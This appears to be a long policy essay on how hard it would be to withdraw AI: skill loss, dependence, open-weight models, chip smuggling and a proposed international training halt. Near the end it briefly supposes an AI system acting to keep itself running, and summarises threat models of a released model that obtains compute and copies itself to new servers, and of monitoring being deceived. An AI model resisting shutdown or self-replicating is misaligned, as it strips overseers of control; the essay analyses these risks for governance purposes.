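A country that stopped using AI would lose the extra output it provides. If people had become worse at working without AI, output would fall below its level before AI was adopted. The country would also have to rebuild whatever AI had replaced, such as older software or whole departments.

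Withdrawing AI does more damage if people have lost skills while relying on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's output is 100 without AI and 130 with it. If people can still work as well as they did before AI, withdrawing it lowers output by 30. But if their unaided ability falls by 10% a year for lack of practice, output without AI after three years is 100 × 0.9³, or about 73, so withdrawal lowers output by 57. The table compares this with a slower decline of 2% a year.

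| Years of AI use before withdrawal | Loss if unaided ability falls 10% a year | Loss if it falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 |
| 3 | 57 | 36 |
| 5 | 71 | 40 |
| 10 | 95 | 48 |

These are losses in the first year after AI is withdrawn. The loss of 30 lasts as long as the country goes without AI, but the rest shrinks as people relearn the work.

Rebuilding takes time too. In May 2021 Ireland's health service shut down all its computers after a ransomware attack. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. Restoring the systems took about four months, although the attackers handed over the decryption key within a week. A government withdrawing AI could at least choose the date and prepare for it.

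The dependence argument's claim that no government would survive such a loss is too strong, because voters sometimes forgive a large temporary loss that they think necessary. New Zealand's output fell by about a tenth in the second quarter of 2020, when the government closed most businesses to stop Covid-19. That October the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, led her party to an outright majority. But a fall from 130 to 100 is 23%, slightly less than the fall in American output between 1929 and 1933, and President Hoover lost the 1932 election by a landslide. A loss of 57 would be far beyond anything New Zealanders accepted.

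### What AI has added to output so far

Studies of particular jobs show some large gains from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the most skilled became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

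The measured effect of AI on programmers' productivity depends heavily on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025. AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations overall, a moderate gain. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, but only 0.19 inside companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two figures differs reliably from zero. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, whereas most professional programmers work on large bodies of existing code and coordinate with colleagues.

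Programmers can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomized trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The tools they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The misjudgment is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

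Newer evidence from one company shows a much larger effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that set out to double its developers' output with AI. By April 2026, ten months after the firm announced this goal, the number of code changes submitted per developer had nearly doubled. Submissions rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by about 50% as use accumulated. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so some of the gain may reflect who chose to use it most. There was almost no gain in older code, and colleagues could not review changes as fast as developers wrote them with AI. The firm's useful output therefore probably rose by less than the number of submissions.

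Most companies have noticed little effect from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A smaller American survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found adoption "widespread but shallow" at most firms, which had mainly bought subscriptions.

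National statistics are hard to interpret because they move for many reasons. American productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 (Fleming, 2026, *Q1 2026*) and by 2.1% in the year to the third (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Growth in single quarters varies even more. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) puts the annual rate for that quarter at 3.6%. The rate was 4.9% a year earlier, and economists at Morgan Stanley thought much of that rise was cyclical (Fortune, 2026).

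The Kansas City Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that productivity grew faster between late 2023 and mid-2025 in industries that had adopted more AI. But adoption explained only about 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Harvard's tracker estimated in August 2026 that AI was saving 2.1% of American working hours. That is compatible with the Kansas City Fed's results, because spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, it is about half a percentage point a year, which would be easy to miss in figures that vary so much.

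### Do people lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that in 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

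That is a relative fall of about a fifth within months, much faster than the 10% a year in the illustration. But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomize anything. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors may also have reserved the AI for the patients they were most worried about, which would lower the detection rate in the remaining procedures without any loss of skill.

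A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant.

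The Norwegian study is better suited to the question because it actually withdrew AI, but it is small. The margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better unaided colonoscopies. The three studies leave open whether doctors' skills fade after they start using AI, and they don't support any general rate of decay, such as 10% a year.

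Some workers learn from AI. When outages interrupted the AI assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, customer-support agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. One possible reason is that they remembered and reused good answers the assistant had shown them. Workers learn less from a system that only marks a spot on a screen, and they may learn nothing from an AI agent that finishes a job on its own.

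### Skills that people never learn

AI could also reduce fallback capacity if newcomers never learn to do the job alone, even if experienced workers keep their skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers and a code library that none of them had used. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz, a difference of about 15% of the marks (reported in the paper as 17%).

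The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. Within the AI group, the four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may already have been more interested in learning. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember months later.

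Other experiments have found both gains and losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies of programming students and found no significant effect on exam results. The first two results are similar to Shen and Tamkin's, in that people tend to keep what they learn when they ask AI to explain things but not when they ask it to do the work.

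Schools and employers may be slow to notice if people learn less when they use AI. In interviews for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a student described getting the same grades in two courses but learning much more in one, and felt they had mostly "got better at using GPT" in the other. A senior developer said that people become senior by learning how work should not be done, and that juniors no longer get to learn from bad examples. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a country could lose its ability to work without AI while its exam results stay the same.

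The share of workers who trained without AI would fall slowly. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. Even if no newcomer ever learned to work without AI, about three quarters of the workforce after ten years would still have trained without it, though many might be out of practice.

### Fewer computer science students

Fewer newcomers may be entering computing as well. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026. Over two years, enrollment in the field fell by 18% in undergraduate programs and 27% in graduate programs, while undergraduate enrollment in all subjects rose slightly. If these students are staying away because they expect AI to do the work, the United States will later have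 fewer people who could replace AI.

That inference has several weaknesses. The enrollment figures don't record students' reasons, and a poor job market would keep students away whether AI or something else had caused it. Some students may be learning to program in other degrees. The fall also follows years of rapid growth. American universities have recently awarded roughly 110,000 bachelor's degrees in the field each year, so a lasting fall of 18% would mean about 20,000 fewer graduates a year in a country with more than 1.5 million software developers. That reduction would take many years to shrink the workforce much.

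Enrollment can also recover. Computer science lost a large share of its American students after the dot-com crash of 2000, and the number of degrees later rose far above its old peak. But that recovery took about a decade and happened because employers wanted programmers again. If AI keeps doing the work, employers have no reason to signal that demand to students until after AI is gone.

### When AI suddenly became unavailable

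Sudden interruptions show more directly what people lose. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and two teams of economists used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ban and the four after. The total output of experienced Italian developers did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, but the effect then faded.

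Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and reached a different result. Losing ChatGPT reduced their measure of productivity by 6.4%, with the largest drop among beginners, and developers took up fewer new programming languages. The longer period is an advantage, since four days may be too short for a missing tool to affect a project. But both teams counted actions on GitHub, such as submitting code, and a developer who works in smaller steps will seem more productive without achieving more.

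The Italian ban was also a very incomplete withdrawal. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that GitHub's own AI coding tool and other chatbots still worked. They also found tentative signs that Italians were using location-hiding software to get round the ban. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that some of the developers may never have used ChatGPT. Above all, ChatGPT was only four months old, so nobody had had time to forget how to program without it. The ban therefore provides some evidence about the lost productivity in the illustration, but almost none about decayed skills. A similar ban in 2026 could have a much larger effect.

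Outages are more recent but much shorter. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all failed on the same afternoon. According to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a report in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, Anthropic's models slowed sharply at 15:23 local time and recovered at 18:16, while OpenAI's trouble lasted from 16:43 to 18:55. The two overlapped for about an hour and a half, when switching to a rival was little help. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States.

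By contrast, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and within hours airlines were cancelling thousands of flights and hospitals were postponing operations. The comparison suggests that few essential services in September 2026 needed a chatbot minute to minute. But most office work can wait three hours, so the comparison can't show how these services would manage for a year without AI.

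### How much dependence there is now, and how fast it may grow

The Harvard tracker's figures give a rough idea of the present loss. If workers used all the time AI saves them to produce more, withdrawing AI would reduce US output by about 2%. If their unaided ability had also fallen by 10% a year for three years in the 5.3% of working hours that involve AI, output would fall by another 1.4%, for a total of about 3.5%. US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Withdrawal would therefore be painful, and a fall in AI investment and share prices would make it worse, but countries have been through losses of this size.

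This estimate could be too high or too low. Workers may overstate the time they save, as the developers in Becker and colleagues' trial did. But a survey of workers misses AI systems that run without a person operating them, such as an agent that answers customers overnight. Dependence is also much deeper in some places than the average. A software team that produces 50% more with AI would lose a third of its output without it, even if nobody's skills had declined.

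Forecasts of the gains differ by a factor of about five. The Canadian bank BMO reports that most private-sector economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth. Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated in early 2026 that it would add 1.0 to 1.2 points. At 0.2 points a year, reaching the 30% gain in the illustration would take about 130 years. It would take 24 years at 1.1 points and about nine at 3 points, which is higher than either forecast. AI has improved greatly since early 2026, so the faster rates deserve more weight than they did then.

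Dependence may also deepen suddenly when firms reorganise. Many American factories first used electricity by replacing their steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. They gained little and could have gone back to steam fairly easily. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings. Those factories could not have gone back without being rebuilt. Firms that have only bought AI subscriptions resemble the factories with one large motor. They have gained little so far and could stop without much trouble, but both may change when they redesign their work around AI.

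### Paying to keep a way back

Aviation has long worked to keep people able to do what a machine normally does. Autopilots control most of a long flight, but airlines still carry two pilots and test them regularly in simulators. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and failed to recover it, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

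Practice has to cover the right skills. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, while many had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. An office that wanted to stay able to work without AI would likewise have to let staff make whole decisions themselves, not just approve the AI's answers.

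Suppose people in the earlier illustration spend 5% of their working time practising without AI, and that this slows the decay of their skills from 10% a year to 2%. They still produce something while practising, so output falls only from 130 to about 128.5, and the total loss over three years is nearly 5. If the country then withdraws AI, its people can produce 94 instead of 73. Even if that advantage of 21 lasted only one year, the practice would be worthwhile if the chance of withdrawal were above about 23%. The true threshold would be lower, because skilled people also catch AI's mistakes while it is still in use.

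Practising without AI can sometimes harm other people. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found a polyp in 39.5% of patients when they used AI, up from 31.9% before they had it. If a hospital made them practise without AI, they could miss polyps in some patients, who would gain nothing from the country's ability to manage without it. Using simulated cases or having AI review the recording afterwards would reduce that risk.

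Practice also can't replace people who have left. If a tax office has cut its staff from ten to four, it has only four people to do the work, however well practiced they are. Backups of this kind could keep the most essential services running at a lower level while an office hired and trained others.

An abandoned skill is easier to restore while some people still have it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to make it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The textbooks still existed and some officers still knew the method, so students could learn the basics in a few hours.

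A navy has an obvious reason to pay for its crews to practise working without their equipment, because it expects enemies to attack that equipment. A private firm has much less reason to pay for its staff to practise working without AI. Much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country if AI is ever withdrawn, and a competitor that skips the practice can charge less. Airlines can afford such practice partly because regulators require it of all of them.

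## Could AI be withdrawn once it has spread?

Withdrawing AI would be bearable if staff could still work without it, but someone also has to be able to carry out the withdrawal. It is fairly easy to stop training new models or close a hosted service, but much harder to remove downloaded copies of open-weight models or the published knowledge of how to build AI.

### Training and hosted services

Frontier training is easy to stop because it needs so much equipment. According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 AI chips to train, although a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI.

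The few companies with that many chips could stop training within a day, and their governments could order them to, but every model they had already trained would remain. Rivals elsewhere would then determine how long the frontier stood still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, estimated that an American pause might delay progress at the frontier by about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably delay it by a couple of years.

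A company can cut off every user of a hosted service in minutes, as the accidental outages of September 2026 showed. But the model's weights (its trained parameters) stay on the company's computers, so it can restart the service at any time. Deleting the weights would make the withdrawal permanent only if no copy survived, and nobody knows how to prove that to a suspicious foreign government. Training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves more along the way. Peter Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and says a developer could secretly keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one.

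### Copies that nobody can recall

In early November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the website Hugging Face for anyone to run (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Hugging Face could remove the file and cloud companies could refuse to run the model, but copies already downloaded would remain.

The best open-weight models are months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two by taking each open model's score on an index of test results and finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. If every hosted service had closed that day, people with the right hardware could still have run a model about as good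 as the best one on sale in early September.

Other measures give a longer gap. In October the research group Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind the leading companies' models in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight models*). *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer than any of these estimates.

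Few people could run the best open models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and both have about 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD (2026) loaded them onto one server with eight of its MI355X chips, but only to check that the model worked, not to measure its speed. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running it on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. The cloud company Northflank (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many customers. A university or a well-funded criminal group could afford the smaller set-ups, but very few households could.

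Smaller models narrow this difference over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A ban on hosted services alone might therefore delay home use of a given capability by only about a year. A halt to training would have more effect, because small models have to be trained too.

Copies of a model would last as long as people kept moving them to new disks, but the chips that run them would wear out. If AI chips last about five years, a government that cut off the supply of new ones would make the largest open models hard to run within a decade. Models that run on ordinary computers would remain usable much longer.

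No company can correct a downloaded model or block its users. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The method worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 per release. The owner of a hosted model could close the account of anyone it caught doing this.

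### Could people forget how to build AI?

The papers that explain how language models work are public and seem impossible to withdraw, but written instructions may not be enough to build a technology. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement, which designers acquire by working beside experienced colleagues and learning from tests. If a generation of designers retired without passing this on, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". Others could build them again, but would have to repeat much of the original work.

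Britain had scientists at Los Alamos during the war, yet it took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb, about twice as long as Los Alamos had needed. Much of that time went into making plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. Fogbank, a material used in American warheads, is a better example of lost know-how. The United States stopped making it around 1989 and later needed more, but few records existed and most of the workers had left. Engineers spent years failing to reproduce it before they discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised. They eventually succeeded, so the loss was temporary.

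Running an AI model takes little of this hands-on knowledge. AMD published instructions for running Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. The user with 16 Nvidia chips found that one of two software packages failed, and posted a report so that others could avoid the problem. Training a frontier model takes much more. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and much of what they have learned from failed training runs is never published. Chipmaking probably depends on experience most. Peter Barnett describes it as one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and notes that new methods have taken decades to mature.

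A long halt could therefore leave fewer people able to train frontier models, and closing the chip factories would destroy skills that are even harder to recover. But uninvention is less likely for AI than for nuclear weapons. Anyone can copy a model without understanding it, so working models could outlast the people able to make them, and newcomers could use those models to learn the published methods. A halt that let people keep using existing AI would also require chip factories to stay open, which would preserve their workers' skills.

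### Why control depends on chips

If nobody can recall files or papers, control over AI has to depend mainly on compute. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which a government can count and stop at a border. Nvidia and a few other companies design nearly all the leading AI chips. A small number of factories, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make virtually all the high-end ones. These factories rely on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need.

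The finished chips are also easy to find, since most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. A campus that draws 200 megawatts needs power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images.

But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Even if large data centers keep the same share of the total, the computing power outside them will grow.

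### Smuggling and China's own chips

US restrictions on selling its best AI chips to China are a test of how well chip controls work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in about a third of China's total computing power, equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and evidence from indictments and press investigations accounts for nearly 300,000. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

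Trade statistics also support this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

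Senators wanted to know how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending them on to China, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave no number. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites press reports on how Megaspeed obtained them. In October 2023 the United States tightened its export controls to block sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and within four days Nvidia had certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. In November 2026 the US government began requiring a licence for exports of AI chips to Singapore,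 Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

Even a small share of the smuggled chips would be enough to break a limit on training. If 1% of the 660,000 ran at half their top speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks, more than twice what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. However, if China joined a halt, its government could search its own companies' data centers and might find chips that were hidden from American customs officers.

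China is also making more chips itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of these were used for Huawei's Ascend chips, they would yield tens of millions of processors a year. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to make, so the number of finished chips will be much lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total AI computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on an estimate of how much computing work its AI industry does. The author's colleague Aqib Zakaria had reached about 2.7 million by counting chips and adding an estimate of what Chinese companies use through Western cloud providers.

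A bill before Congress would ban exports to China of ASML's best older-generation lithography machines, on which SMIC depends. The ban would slow Chinese chip production for now, but it would also give China another reason to develop its own machines. A second, independent supply chain would make any later halt harder to enforce.

### The MIRI proposal for an international halt

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that uses chips to stop progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions. The draft sets limits on the number of operations used in training:

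| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and the relevant ban | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Free |

These limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The lower limit on further training would probably also have prevented Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 on hundreds of kinds of task.

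To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored data centers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Officials would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check that nobody was using them for banned training. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of this checking.

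The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring, and the larger training runs it permits could use only approved methods. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on compute alone would fail as methods improved. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, sabotage or other action to disrupt their work. The halt could last for decades.

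Under the treaty, existing AI would stay in use, and people could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It is therefore a plan to stop frontier development, not to withdraw AI. It would still restrict some open-weight models, because it requires any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory to be monitored. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so anyone running it entirely on AI chips would have to do so in a monitored data center.

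The draft dates from 2025 and assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep. Peter Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful successor. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI research. If he is right, some existing models may be close to meeting Barnett's definition. Enforcing a halt would then require monitoring how people use these models as well as how companies train new ones.

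### How a limit on training wears away

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations, and that better methods cut this to a third every year. After just over two years, the training falls below the threshold for the treaty's ban on new models. After five years, it takes 10²⁵/3⁵, or about 4 × 10²² operations. The table shows how long the training would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, running at half their combined top speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

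| Years of research | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 40 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 18 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2 months |

Peter Barnett cites estimates that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the sixtyfold rate, the same cluster could finish the training in eight months after one year of research, and in four days after two. That pace can't last long, since after five years the training would take two seconds. But progress can come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

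Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor more people and ban more harmless work. If methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. This is the main argument for restricting research, since the figures in the table are based on the assumption that research continues.

### How governments could lose the option

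Peter Barnett identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

His first concern is hardware. Chips could spread to too many owners for anyone to track, or more countries could learn to make them. He considers both difficult to reverse. Someone could also find a way to deceive the monitoring, but he considers this reversible because governments could inspect every job a chip runs or disconnect the chips. Disconnecting them would also end the use of existing AI, which would seriously harm everyone who depends on it.

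Limits on training could stop working even if governments knew where every large cluster was. Developers could split a training run between many small clusters connected over the internet, and leading companies are still publishing research on how to do this. Barnett thinks this would be difficult to reverse. He thinks it would be almost impossible to undo improvements in training methods or new approaches that need far less compute, including ones that let a model work on a problem for longer instead of training it more. Research restrictions could also fail if scientists moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if AI took over their work.

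The other three developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing one that can operate without people. This last kind of model might obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, and warns that even these might fail.

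The remaining developments are political. Dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, and so would an increase in the number of AI powers or a war between the United States and China. Lobbying by AI companies, refusal to accept inspections and unwillingness to punish violations are reversible, because leaders can change their minds. He expects dependence to make a halt harder to support, even though his plan would leave existing AI running.

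These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the rating for hidden chips may be too pessimistic. Chips wear out, so if governments controlled new production, the problem would shrink within several years. The ratings for knowledge and copied models are more convincing, since neither wears out.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict a model's capabilities before training it. He concludes that governments should act before they see clear signs of danger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the necessary laws, technology and institutions an "Off Switch". Governments could build it without deciding to use it. For example, new chips could report their location, and small customers could rent computing power instead of buying chips.

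The argument for caution on the grounds that there may be no warning has a weakness, because it is equally strong every year and can justify almost any precaution. It works best for cheap measures such as keeping track of chips, which could also help governments catch smugglers. It is a weaker reason to ban research, because a ban would sacrifice useful discoveries from the first day.

### Objections to a halt

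A halt that leaves existing AI in use is easier to accept but also easier to break. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in just over two days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. They chose to leave existing AI in use as a compromise, and they rely on other countries to respond quickly to a violation. It is also uncertain whether states would agree to either version.

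Detecting secret AI projects is the harder technical problem. Countries may not let foreign inspectors into the military data centers where they keep AI chips, and a state expecting a halt has a reason to stockpile chips first. The 6,600 smuggled chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 10 megawatts, no more than a large factory, so satellites could easily miss them. Inspectors have a better chance of finding the people involved, because a secret project would need scarce researchers whose colleagues might notice if they disappeared. Inspectors would lose this advantage if AI could do the research.

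The treaty would also create powers that governments could abuse. Officials would track researchers and decide which methods they may use, and the two leading governments could block changes to the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without the treaty one to ten people might control superintelligence. That reply conflicts somewhat with their main argument that nobody yet knows how to control such a system. It is still reasonable to worry both that a few people will control it and that nobody will, when nobody knows which is more likely.

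Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them. Those safeguards would come under the most pressure if the research ban failed. Governments would then have to either give up the halt or monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

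## How AI systems themselves add to the momentum

AI systems already add to the momentum behind their own spread by helping to build their successors. A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce if AI could do the research. AI systems also become part of the organizations that would have to remove them, and some users grow attached to them and object when a company withdraws them. A system might also act to keep itself running, which is the only one of these effects that would require it to have something like aims of its own.

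### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company reached its goal of having an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

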